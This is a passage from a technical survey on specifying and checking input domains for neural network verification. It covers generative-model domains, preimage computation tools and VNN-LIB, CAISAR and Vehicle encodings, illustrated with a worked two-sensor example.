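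DroNet may satisfy some of the remaining properties on realistic images, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove this. The GAN's images also contained fewer recognisable road features, so the GAN may not produce the scenes that would reveal the other violations. The experiment used no verifiers because those tools couldn't handle networks and models of this size.

### Why real images lie off the surface

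The latent percentages above describe the images that a decoder generates, which differ from the images that the network receives. A decoder with d latent variables can produce at most a d-dimensional surface. In the clothing experiment, this was a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Many pixels in a real image vary slightly and independently, so a real image will almost never lie exactly on that surface.

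The sensor example shows what can go wrong. The map g(s) = (s, s) produces only pairs of identical readings, and f = 0.5 for all of them. But another network,

0.5 − 100|x₁ − x₂|,

also gives 0.5 on the whole diagonal and passes the same check. Its output is negative whenever the readings differ by more than 0.005. If each sensor's error is equally likely to lie anywhere within ±0.05, this happens for about 90% of real readings. The proof covers every value of s, yet the network fails most of the time.

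A proof over generated images supports a claim about real images only if each real image is close to a generated one and the network behaves acceptably on both. Adversarial examples show that the second condition can fail even when the two images look the same to a person.

### Adding a tolerance around each generated image

One remedy is to give the surface some thickness by letting every pixel vary a little:

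{g(z) + e : z in Z, and |eᵢ| ≤ η for every pixel i}.

In the sensor example, setting η = 0.05 widens the diagonal to the strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1. The original network still passes on this strip, with f ≥ 0.4, and the second network now fails, as it should. But the verifier has to search over every pixel's variation as well as the few latent variables.

To choose η, the engineer needs to know how far real images lie from the surface. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, formalise this distance for a generator that alters a given image x, for example by changing the lighting. They train it on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a real altered version of x, and define the set

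S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The set has the necessary subset property, with error δ, if it contains an image within distance δ of x̃. The same test works for a generator that doesn't start from a given image. For each held-out image, the engineer searches for the latent point whose image is closest in L∞ distance. Finding a point whose image is within η of the held-out image proves that the held-out image is covered, so an imperfect search can only underestimate the share of held-out images that are covered.

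Wong and Kolter also prove a bound on this error for a conditional VAE, the type of generator they use. For each pair, the encoder gives a distribution of latent values that could explain x̃. Let E be the average squared distance between x̃ and the images decoded from that distribution. If the latent ball contains a share 1 − α of the distribution, at least one point in the ball decodes to an image whose squared distance from x̃ is at most E/(1 − α), since otherwise the average would exceed E. For example, if E is 9 and the ball contains 90% of the distribution, the bound is 10.

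The bound applies to the pair on which the engineer measured E, and E may be larger for a new image. It approaches zero only if the model reconstructs images perfectly and the encoder's distribution matches the one used for generation, which Wong and Kolter say may be unattainable in practice.

Their measured errors were 0.005 for common corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, such as blur, and 0.006 for changes in lighting. If these are mean squared differences per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel differs by about 0.07, or 18 of 255 brightness levels. The tolerance η would have to be larger, because it must cover the largest difference in an image. Even the typical difference exceeds the 0.05 allowed in the 2021 verification contest.

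### An invertible map

Abu Zaid and colleagues avoid the thin surface by using a flow, an invertible generative model with as many latent variables as the image has pixels. Each image x has exactly one latent code, F⁻¹(x), so an engineer can test whether a real image belongs to the domain by computing its code.

Their flow, VeriFlow, uses a component called additive coupling. It splits the variables into two groups, a and b, and computes

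(a, b) → (a, b + m(a)),

where m is a ReLU network. Subtracting m(a) reverses the step, however complicated m is. For the sensors, a could be the first reading s and b the difference between the readings, e. The map (s, e) → (s, s + e) carries the box with s between 0 and 1 and |e| ≤ 0.1 onto the strip, apart from small overhangs at its ends. The second latent variable represents the sensor errors that the map g(s) = (s, s) left out.

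The whole flow F is piecewise affine, meaning the latent space divides into regions and F is a linear map plus a constant on each. A verifier that handles ReLU networks can therefore represent F exactly.

The Jacobian determinant of F is also constant. This number measures how much F expands or shrinks volumes near a point, and the density of an image is

p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J|,

where p_B is the density of the latent distribution and J is the Jacobian matrix of F⁻¹. If the determinant is the same everywhere, one image is more likely than another exactly when its latent code is. Without this condition, the order can change. A flow that shrinks one region tenfold raises the density there tenfold, so an unlikely set of latent codes could produce the most likely images.

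Finally, Abu Zaid and colleagues choose a latent distribution whose density depends only on |z|₁ = |z₁| + … + |zₙ| and falls as this sum grows. The most likely codes with total probability q are then those with

|z|₁ ≤ r(q),

where r(q) is the value that the sum stays below with probability q. The flow carries these codes onto the most likely images with the same total probability, a density level set. This set may be curved and irregular in image space, but its latent description needs only linear constraints. With a helper variable tᵢ for each zᵢ, the constraints are tᵢ ≥ zᵢ, tᵢ ≥ −zᵢ and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ r(q).

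### Checking the flow against held-out images

The probability q comes from the flow, so it equals coverage only if the flow's distribution matches that of the operating inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues test this by converting images of each MNIST digit to latent codes and comparing the codes with the chosen latent distribution.

The first comparison applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the sizes |z|₁. For digit 0, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0375, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.152). Some other digits didn't meet the acceptance criterion directly.

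The codes then failed the radiality test, which checks whether they are spread evenly over all directions. Each latent variable should be positive as often as negative, but only about half of the 784 variables passed this check. A second test of the directions gave a p-value of numerically zero. The codes therefore have roughly the right sizes but leave some directions empty. The researchers conclude that the level sets contain the digit images well but probably also contain images unlike the data.

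If the sizes don't match well, one suggested fix is to recalibrate r so that the set contains a share q of held-out images. This is the same step as choosing the radius of a Mahalanobis ellipsoid on separate data. If r is the largest |z|₁ among the held-out images, the same coverage limit applies, whether or not the flow's density is right. The same score can also serve as a runtime detector. But recalibration can't put real data in the empty directions.

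### A robustness proof over part of the level set

Abu Zaid and colleagues used the flow for digit 0 to state robustness for a whole population of images. The property requires that, for every image in the level set, the classifier assigns the same class to every other image within ε of it. A single proof would then replace separate proofs for each test image. When stating this property, they write that the level set contains a fraction 1 − q of the data, but by their definition the fraction is q.

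The verifier Marabou completed the proof for ε = 0.001 in 3.7 seconds, about the time it needed for 170 individual images. But Marabou behaved erratically when it had to combine several networks, so the researchers confined the latent values to a box containing less than 1% of the level set. The proof therefore doesn't cover the intended set. The individual images in the comparison also came from this box rather than from MNIST, and the researchers acknowledge that the running times may be optimistic.

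The value of ε also limits what the proof adds. If pixels run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart, so a ball of radius 0.001 around one such image contains no other 8-bit image. The verifier found a counterexample at ε = 0.1.

Replacing the level set with a box loses far more in high dimensions than "less than 1%" suggests. The largest box that fits inside the set |z|₁ ≤ r fills n!/nⁿ of its volume, which is half in two dimensions, 0.04% in ten and about 10⁻³³⁹ in 784. A latent distribution that depends on the largest |zᵢ| instead of the sum would make the level set a cube, which every verifier accepts. Abu Zaid and colleagues considered this in an earlier version of the paper, but their first experiments suggested that such a flow would be harder to fit to the data. In that version too, they proved a property over only part of a level set,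 but they used the flow to find more informative counterexamples, which resembled the digits 7 and 8 instead of noise.

### A latent space attached to the network's own features

*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) identifies three weaknesses in placing a decoder before a network. The latent set may leave out intended images or include unintended ones. The decoder may also fail to reproduce a variation, such as a change of pose, which makes the network appear insensitive to it. The verifier also has to analyse both the decoder and the network, which takes a lot of computation.

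Their alternative divides the network into early layers, which extract features from the image, and a final part, which classifies them. They attach an invertible encoder e to the features and define the latent set in the encoder's output. The verifier then analyses only e⁻¹ and the final part of the network. A real image has an exact code in this space, so a set around that code always includes the image's features. A decoder still turns counterexamples into pictures, but the proof does not involve it.

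They tested both approaches on a network that classifies faces by gender. Each query checked whether the classification stays the same along a straight line between the latent codes of two images that differ by a flip of the head. The table gives the results of 100 queries for a network with 72,000 ReLU units.

| Method | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
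| Small decoder | 59 | 41 | 0 | 32.8 s |
| Deeper decoder | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 s |
| Largest decoder | 0 | 21 | 79 | No proofs |
| Invertible encoder, 392 latent variables | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 s |

The invertible encoder is clearly faster. It also produces more proofs, but its guarantee isn't necessarily stronger, because each method defines a different latent space and the lines between codes pass through different variations.

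A line also covers very little of the latent space, so the code of a real image can be close to the line and still be outside the verified set. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the distance from the line to the codes of real intermediate poses and found that it was small for most queries. When they instead let all latent variables vary within a box, they could prove fewer than 10% of queries, even with a half-width of 0.01.

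The difference between latent points and images also appears in the counterexamples. Only 34% of the counterexamples for faces still violated the property when they were decoded into images and run through the full network, compared with 85% for traffic signs and 70% for clothing. A short search starting from each failed counterexample raised these shares to between 92% and 100%.

Hanspal and Lomuscio don't claim to solve the first weakness. To support using boxes in a VAE's latent space, they cite conditions that Wong and Kolter proved, but those conditions bound a distance to real images and don't guarantee that the set contains those images.

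### Comparing generated and recorded frames

An engineer can combine the two kinds of map by using known state variables for the geometry and latent variables for everything else. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) takes this approach for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A GAN produces each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables, which have to account for all other variation in the scene.

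*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made this proof possible. The researchers reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They then replaced the GAN, which was trained on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof therefore applies to the smaller network's images, and every stage from the simulator onwards can introduce differences from a real runway.

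Comparing pixels doesn't show whether these differences affect the network's output. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead plots a perception network's position estimates from generated frames and from held-out frames against the true position.

An engineer can use this comparison to test the proof directly. For each recorded frame with a known state, the network's output should lie within the range the verifier computed for generated images of that state. A single output outside the range shows that the generated images don't represent all the real ones. Thousands of outputs inside the range support using the model, but only for the runways, weather and lighting in the recordings.

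## Computing the inputs on which a property holds

The methods so far start with a set of inputs and check whether the property holds on it. An engineer can also work backwards, fixing the postcondition and computing which inputs produce outputs that satisfy it. The result doesn't show which inputs the network will receive, so it can't replace a stated domain, but it is useful to compare with one.

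### The weakest precondition

Let X be the full range of possible inputs. The weakest precondition of a network f for a postcondition Q is

W = {x in X : Q(f(x))}.

"Weakest" means least restrictive, since W contains every precondition on which the property holds. Researchers also call W the preimage of the outputs that Q allows.

For the two-sensor network, we can find W by checking which of the two ReLU units are on. If x₁ > x₂, only the first unit is on, and f = 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂) is positive when x₁ − x₂ < 0.5. If x₂ > x₁, only the second unit is on, and f is positive when x₂ − x₁ < 0.5. If the readings are equal, both units are off and f = 0.5. So W is the band |x₁ − x₂| < 0.5, which fills 75% of the unit square and contains the whole strip of real readings.

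That took three cases, but a network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing W exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. W can also consist of many separate pieces. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) reviews architectures that make the task easier, but these restrict what a network can compute. For example, invertible networks allow only one input for each output.

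Exact computation is practical on small slices of the input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, computed W in seconds on two-dimensional slices for an ACAS Xu network and plotted the network's advisory for each position of the intruder. The plot showed a band behind and to the left of the ownship where the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder. Recognising this band as a fault still required knowing what the network should have advised.

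### Inner and outer approximations

When W is too hard to compute, an engineer can compute an inner and an outer approximation instead. An inner approximation is a subset of W, so the property holds on all of it. An outer approximation contains W, so the property fails everywhere outside it.

For the sensors, a grid of 25 cells with sides of 0.2 covers the unit square. The largest and smallest differences between the readings in a cell depend only on how many steps the cell is from the diagonal.

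| Steps from the diagonal | Cells | Difference between the readings | Property f > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 to 0.2 | Holds throughout |
| 1 | 8 | 0 to 0.4 | Holds throughout |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Holds in part |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Holds in part |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 to 1 | Fails throughout |

The 13 cells where the property holds throughout form an inner approximation that covers 52% of the square. Adding the ten mixed cells gives an outer approximation that covers 92%. Smaller cells bring both figures closer to 75%, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2024) computes both kinds of approximation for larger networks and refines them by splitting on the states of neurons as well as on inputs.

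An outer approximation can also provide a guarantee if the engineer computes it for the bad outputs. It then contains every input that violates the property, so the property holds everywhere outside it.

### Bounds from the output constraint

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) computes outer approximations with the INVPROP algorithm. Fast verifiers usually calculate bounds on each neuron from the bounds on the inputs. These bounds are too loose to be useful if the inputs can take any value in X, so INVPROP also uses the constraint on the output.

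The engineer chooses a direction c, and INVPROP computes a lower bound on c·x over all inputs whose outputs meet the constraint. Each direction gives one flat boundary, and together the boundaries enclose a convex region. Write the output constraint as h(x) ≤ 0 and take any number γ ≥ 0. Every input x that meets the constraint then satisfies

c·x ≥ c·x + γh(x) ≥ the minimum of c·x′ + γh(x′) over all x′ in X.

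For the sensors, let c·x be the difference t = x₁ − x₂ and let the constraint be f ≥ 0, so that h = −f = |t| − 0.5. With γ = 0, the output constraint has no effect and the bound is only t ≥ −1. With γ = 1, the expression t + |t| − 0.5 is at least −0.5, so t ≥ −0.5, which is the exact lower edge of the band. Bounding −t in the same way gives the upper edge, t ≤ 0.5.

In a larger network, INVPROP replaces each ReLU with a linear relaxation and searches for good values of γ by gradient ascent. It tightens the bounds on hidden neurons in the same way. It has to repeat this several times, because a tighter bound in one layer can improve the bounds in the layers before and after it.

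In one test, the researchers used INVPROP to find which states of a simple controlled system lead to a collision with an obstacle up to ten steps later. They chained ten copies of the one-step network, which had layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons. With 40 directions, INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute a region with 1.46 times the area of the true set. The best earlier tool took 43 seconds, and its region was about 4,000 times too large. INVPROP's region contains every state that leads to the collision, so any state outside it is safe from that collision.

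A convex region fits a set poorly when the set has separate parts. The sensor network's violating inputs form two triangles in opposite corners of the square. The smallest convex region around both contains the middle of the diagonal, where f = 0.5. Dividing the square into quadrants and enclosing the violating inputs in each separately removes all the excess area. In a test on a small out-of-distribution detector, the same division reduced the region from 4.39 to 1.14 times the area of the true set.

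Kotha and colleagues expect this kind of splitting to become difficult with many inputs, and the computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth. On a network with 167,000 neurons, they used output constraints to speed up ordinary robustness proofs but did not compute a preimage.

### Guessing boxes and checking them

Liu, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks*, compute inner approximations made of boxes. Their tool, PreBoxes, works as follows:

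1. Add layers to the network that turn the postcondition into a single number, which is positive when the postcondition holds.
2. Divide the input range into small boxes.
3. Test points on the edges of each box, and set aside any box where a point violates the postcondition.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes that passed into larger ones.
5. Run a verifier on each merged box and keep those with a proof.
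6. Divide the more promising failures again and repeat.

Testing the corners of the 25 sensor cells rules out all but the 13 good ones. Four overlapping squares with sides of 0.4 cover these 13 cells exactly, so the verifier runs four times instead of 13. Testing a few points can miss a violation in the middle of a box, but the verifier then catches it.

The researchers estimated W's volume by random sampling and measured what share of it the proved boxes contain. They tested two networks or properties in most cases.

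| Networks | Inputs | Postcondition | Share of W in the proved boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, which balances a pole (128 neurons) | 4 | Push left; push right | 80.5%; 78.2% |
| ACAS Xu (300 neurons) | 5 | From property 2 | 46.9%; 43.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | From property 7 | 40.2%; 7.6% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | From property 8 | 37.6%; 5.6% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | From properties 3 and 4 | 1.3%; 0.8% |
| Database query estimators (1,024–2,048 neurons) | 4–6 | Output within a range or below a limit | 55.2% to 99.9% |

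An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues found nothing for CartPole over the same wide input range but did better than PreBoxes over a narrow one.

These percentages measure the algorithm's performance, not the network's. A network that meets the postcondition on only a tiny region scores 100% if PreBoxes finds all of it. The percentages are also shares of volume, so they don't measure coverage of the system's operating range. For ACAS Xu, a twelfth of the volume searched is outside that range because it has ownship speeds below 100 ft/s.

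Liu and colleagues argue that even the regions covering about 1% of W are substantial, because their boxes have long sides on average. But that average combines feet, radians and feet per second, so distance dominates it. A box that allowed every distance but only one bearing, one heading and one pair of speeds would have no volume, yet its sides would average over 12,000, more than those of almost every box they report.

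### Growing a region from a known point

Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEVIS*, start from a point c where the property holds and find the nearest violation by solving

minimise ‖x − c‖ subject to f(x) ≤ 0.

A mixed-integer program that encodes the network can find the smallest distance r from a centre c to an input that violates the property. Every input closer to c than r then satisfies the property. In the sensor example, the nearest violation to (0.5, 0.3) in L∞ distance is (0.65, 0.15), so r = 0.15. The centre (0.5, 0.5) gives a larger region, with r = 0.25.

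LEVIS-α looks for a better centre for the ball by finding violations in several opposite directions, moving the centre to the average of those violations, and repeating until the radius settles. LEVIS-β instead collects many balls, placing each new centre just inside the surface of an earlier ball.

For a power-grid network with three inputs and fewer than 100 neurons, the exact calculation gave an L∞ radius of 16.24, while a standard bound based on how fast the output can change gave 4.52. For MNIST image classifiers with 894 neurons, most balls that LEVIS-β found had a radius below 0.07. Like the small balls around training images, these probably contain few new images.

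The image experiments also used a faster solver that is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only under certain conditions. The researchers report a gap of up to 0.004 from the optimum. If the solver misses the nearest violation, that violation lies inside the supposedly verified ball. An engineer who uses this solver should therefore run a complete verifier on each ball, perhaps after shrinking it slightly.

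### Learning a region from samples

In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) present RF-ProVe, a method that gives up certainty for speed. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to predict which inputs satisfy the postcondition. Each tree divides the input range into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes whose samples all satisfy the postcondition, draws n new random points in each, and keeps a box only if all n satisfy it too.

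If less than a share R of a box's volume satisfies the postcondition, the probability that all n points do is below Rⁿ. Choosing

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

makes this probability at most δ. The experiments used R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, so n = 1,379. The guarantee is therefore that a box where more than 0.5% of the volume violates the postcondition has less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

An accepted box may still contain violations, and these can matter more than their volume suggests. The box for ACAS Xu property 3 takes up 2.5 parts in 100 million of the input space. A network could violate the property everywhere in that box and still meet a 99.5% guarantee over the full input space.

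The confidence also applies to each box separately. Marzari and colleagues give the total number of test points for 1,024 boxes as under 1.5 million, which matches 1,379 per box with no adjustment for the number of boxes. If all 1,024 were just below the required purity, about one would pass on average. RF-ProVe also skips the new test when a box already contains n training samples. The calculation assumes independent points, so it doesn't apply to these samples, which helped to select the box.

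A second theorem guarantees that the boxes contain a minimum share of W, but it assumes that W is a union of boxes. This assumption fails even for the sensor network, whose band has slanted edges. The theorem also needs far more samples than the experiments used. The CartPole test, with four inputs and trees of depth 5, used 20,000 samples, but the theorem's formula requires over 1.4 billion. The shares of W in the table below are therefore estimates from separate random samples. The first row is for networks that advise on vertical collision avoidance, and the other three are for control tasks.

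| Task | PREMAP: boxes, share of W, time | RF-ProVe: boxes, share of W, time | RF-ProVe: volume in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s | 0.06% |
| CartPole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s | 0.3% |
| Lunar Lander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s | 0.3% |
| Dubins Rejoin | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s | 0.3% |

An exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS and could not handle the other networks. RF-ProVe is faster and produces fewer boxes than PREMAP on most tasks, but PREMAP's boxes contain no violations. An engineer who needs a proof could use RF-ProVe's boxes as guesses and run a verifier on each, as PreBoxes does.

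### DeepInfer's layer-by-layer conditions

Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, also describe their conditions as weakest preconditions, but use them to predict whether a network's output is correct. Their tool, DeepInfer, starts from the postcondition that the output is at least 0.95 and works back one layer at a time. If a linear layer computes Wx + b (W is now the weight matrix) and its output must be at least n, the rule requires

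x ≥ γn − b, where γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

The matrix γ is a least-squares inverse of the layer. For a sigmoid layer, the rule first replaces n with ln(n/(1 − n)), which reverses the sigmoid. The final result is a threshold for each input field.

These conditions are not sound in the sense used by verifiers. For a one-neuron layer y = −x with the postcondition y ≥ 1, γ = −1 and the printed rule gives x ≥ −1, but the correct condition is x ≤ −1. The input x = 0 satisfies the rule but violates the postcondition. The inverse in the formula also doesn't exist for a layer with more inputs than outputs, such as the last layer in the paper's example, so the software must calculate something else there.

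DeepInfer can still be tested as a heuristic. It counts how often validation records violate each field's condition and uses the average count as a threshold. For new data, it broadly classifies a prediction as trustworthy if more fields have counts below the threshold than above it.

The researchers tested 29 classifiers on four tabular datasets. For the more accurate models, they report a recall of 0.98, meaning that DeepInfer trusted 98% of correct predictions, compared with 0.59 for an earlier tool, SelfChecker. But a tool that trusts every prediction has a recall of 1, and the detailed results show that DeepInfer often came close to doing so. It caught one of 34 wrong predictions by one diabetes model and none for ten of the 29 models. It caught the most for a bank-customer model, flagging 550 of 1,024 wrong predictions, but it also flagged 533 of 1,092 correct ones, which is little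 better than flagging at random.

Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between broken conditions and wrong predictions. The correlation seems to be between totals across models, and the larger datasets naturally have more of both. Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent for another diabetes model, with one listing 116 predictions flagged as wrong and the other listing none.

### The circularity objection

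With a sound method, an engineer could take the computed region as the precondition and report that the network satisfies the property on all of it. This would be true of any network, because the region contains only inputs on which the property holds. For example, the network 0.5 − 100|x₁ − x₂| from the previous section fails on about 90% of real readings, but the proof succeeds over its computed region, the narrow band where the readings differ by less than 0.005. A network that always outputs −1 also passes, because its region is empty.

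The proof can fail only if the domain comes from a source other than this computation. Sotoudeh and Thakur make a related point with a network that predicts cancer from a patient's age and family history. The network returns a prediction even for an impossible patient, such as a 1,000-year-old with 110% of the family dead of cancer. The limits on age and family history have to come from knowledge about patients because they can't be calculated from the network.

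The same objection applies when an engineer narrows a domain until the counterexamples disappear, for example by lowering the threshold δ of a neural activation pattern.

Liu and colleagues propose using the computed region as a requirement on the rest of the system, which avoids circularity. The system's designers must then show that only inputs in the region reach the network, or add a runtime monitor that rejects the others. Although the property still holds on the region by construction, the claim that the network receives only inputs from that region can be false.

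### Comparing the region with a stated domain

The engineer should write down the operating domain D before computing anything. Let I be an inner approximation of W and O an outer one. Together they divide D into three parts:

- inputs in I, where the property holds
- inputs outside O, where the property fails
- inputs in O but not in I, where the computation hasn't settled the question.

Suppose D for the sensor network includes the strip of normal readings and the case where the second sensor is stuck at 0 while the first reads anything from 0 to 1. The 13 good cells contain the whole strip, so the property holds whenever both sensors work. When the second sensor is stuck, the same cells prove the property for readings of the first sensor up to 0.4. The property fails for readings above 0.8, and the grid leaves those from 0.4 to 0.8 undecided.

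The uncovered remainder is everything in D outside I, here the stuck-sensor readings above 0.4. Smaller cells would show that the property holds up to 0.5 and fails from there on. More computation can't fix those failures, so the engineer has to retrain the network, add a fallback for a stuck sensor, or exclude the fault from the operating conditions and explain why it can't occur or how the system will detect it.

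The report should use operational terms, such as "second sensor stuck at 0, first sensor above 0.4", to describe the inputs that the proof does not cover, so that a domain expert can judge how serious they are. Volume is a poor measure of their importance because the stuck-sensor readings lie on one edge of the square and have no area. By volume, the proof covers 100% of D, even though the network gives the wrong output for half of that edge.

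## Encoding the domain for a verifier and checking it

After choosing a domain, an engineer has to write it in a format that a verifier can read. Mistakes in this step are hard to notice, because the verifier proves the property for whatever set the file describes, even if the engineer meant a different one.

### A query for the two sensors

The standard format is VNN-LIB, which the field's annual competition uses. In version 2.0, after an opening line that gives the version number, the query for the strip of normal sensor readings is:

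```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[1] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

`X[0]` and `X[1]` are the two readings and `Y[0]` is the output. Four assertions keep the readings between 0 and 1, and two more limit their difference to 0.1. The final assertion negates the postcondition f > 0, so any solution would be a counterexample. None exists, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

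The engineer has to negate the postcondition by hand. If the final line is the postcondition itself, `(> Y[0] 0.0)`, the verifier returns an ordinary pair such as (0.5, 0.5), which looks like a counterexample but satisfies the property.

To include the case where the second sensor is stuck at 0, the engineer can replace the two lines about the difference with a single "or":

```
(assert (or (and (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 0.1)
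                 (<= (- X[1] X[0]) 0.1))
            (== X[1] 0.0)))
```

The verifier then finds a real fault, such as (0.9, 0). Cordeiro and colleagues warn that each alternative in an "or" can make verification require much more computation.

### What VNN-LIB can express

Cordeiro and colleagues describe several gaps in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB. A query could refer to only one network and could not constrain its hidden neurons. It also could not refer to a dataset, so users had to write out every region of a domain made of small regions around training inputs. A robustness property for a single digit image is one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

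*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announced the new version, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains its foundations. A query can now declare several networks, or the same network twice, which suits fairness properties that compare two records. It can also name a hidden layer and constrain its values.

This helps with the hidden boxes described earlier, whose counterexamples may not correspond to any input. In version 2.0, the verifier must find an actual input whose hidden values lie in the box and whose output is wrong, which the engineer can then inspect. However, the verifier has to analyse the whole network instead of only the last layers.

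Version 2.0 queries are still limited to whether a satisfying input exists, and the grammar cannot refer to a dataset. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track came with a 2.0 version. The tools could read most of the new files and used the 1.0 version when a file contained a construct they didn't recognise.

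Sources disagree about whether version 1.0 allowed linear relations between inputs, such as the strip. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as a language of linear arithmetic. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so tools accepted different variants. An engineer can test a particular tool by removing the output assertion and adding `(>= (- X[0] X[1]) 0.5)`. No pair in the strip satisfies this constraint, so a tool that returns one is ignoring the relation.

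### CAISAR and Vehicle

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) and *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) each describe a higher-level language that lets an engineer write the specification once and generate the verifier's queries from it.

| | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Language | WhyML, from the program-verification platform Why3 | A functional language whose types record the size of each array |
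| Datasets | `read_dataset` loads a file of labelled records | `@dataset` declares the data, and the user supplies the file when compiling |
| Validity predicate in the published image example | Each feature lies between a lower and an upper bound | Each pixel lies between 0 and 1 |
| Output | Queries for nine verification tools | Queries for verifiers, training objectives, and statements for the proof assistant Agda |
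| Weakness, according to Cordeiro and colleagues | Types don't record array sizes, so some errors appear only at run time | Connects to far fewer verifiers |

A validity predicate is a named condition that every input must satisfy, which makes the precondition easy for a reviewer to find. The name can mislead, though, because both predicates in the table only bound each input value separately, so an image of pure noise counts as valid. For the sensors, the engineer would have to add the relation between the readings, which in Vehicle is `-0.1 <= x ! 0 - x ! 1 <= 0.1`.

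Loading a dataset saves the engineer from copying it into the query, but it doesn't improve the coverage of small regions around the records.

### Physical units and network units

As with the lending rule, an engineer has to rescale a condition stated in physical units to match the numbers that the network receives. If P is the precondition in physical terms and e is the preprocessing step, the verifier needs the set

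{e(p) : p in P}.

Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about these rescaled numbers with proofs about the rest of the system.

Their example is a network that keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind. It receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position. The road is 6 m wide and the sensor errs by at most 0.25 m, so every reading lies between −3.25 and 3.25 m while the car is on the road. Preprocessing converts a reading x into

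x′ = (x + 4) / 8,

which turns the correct physical limits into network limits of 0.094 and 0.906. The table shows how the same physical limits can lead to the wrong domain.

| Mistake | Limits in the query | Readings the query covers | Share of the required range | Test reading that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 to 0.906 | −3.25 to 3.25 m | 100% | – |
| Forgetting to rescale | −3.25 to 3.25 | −30 to 22 m | 100%, plus impossible readings | 3.3 m is inside |
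| Dividing by 8 without adding 4 | −0.406 to 0.406 | −7.25 to −0.75 m | 38% | 0 m is outside |
| Reading 3.25 m as 3.25 feet | 0.376 to 0.624 | −0.99 to 0.99 m | 30% | 3.2 m is outside |
| Keeping the old limits after retraining with x′ = (x + 3.5) / 7 | 0.094 to 0.906 | −2.84 to 2.84 m | 88% | 3.2 m is outside |
| Rescaling the limits when the network file already contains the rescaling step | 0.094 to 0.906 | 0.09 to 0.91 m | 13% | 0 m is outside |

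Forgetting to rescale will probably produce a counterexample, and converting it back to metres would show a car 20 m from the centre of the road. The mistakes with feet, retraining and double rescaling are harder to notice. Each gives a domain inside the correct one, so if the property holds over the correct domain, the proof also succeeds over the wrong one.

Rescaling can affect the postcondition too. The car's safety proof requires |y + 2x − p| < 1.25, where y is the network's output and x and p are the current and previous readings in metres. In network units, this becomes

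|y + 16x′ − 8p′ − 4| < 1.25.

ACAS Xu also rescales its scores. Property 1 requires a score of at most 1,500. With the constants that Alberti and colleagues give, the network's own output must therefore be at most (1,500 − 7.519) / 373.95 ≈ 3.99. Leaving the limit at 1,500 would allow scores of up to about 561,000, so the proof would establish almost nothing.

Both languages let the engineer write the rescaling in the specification and state the limits in physical units. CAISAR then adds the rescaling to the network as extra operations, which makes verification harder. Alberti and colleagues tested this on the ten ACAS Xu properties, using one network for each. The verifier PyRAT proved six properties in network units but timed out on four of those six in physical units. Another verifier, nnenum, gave the same answers for seven properties and crashed on the other three.

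A third tool, the Python interface to Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that it had proved in network units. Alberti and colleagues consider these counterexamples wrong. They suspect that a difference in numerical precision caused a similar error on a fourth property.

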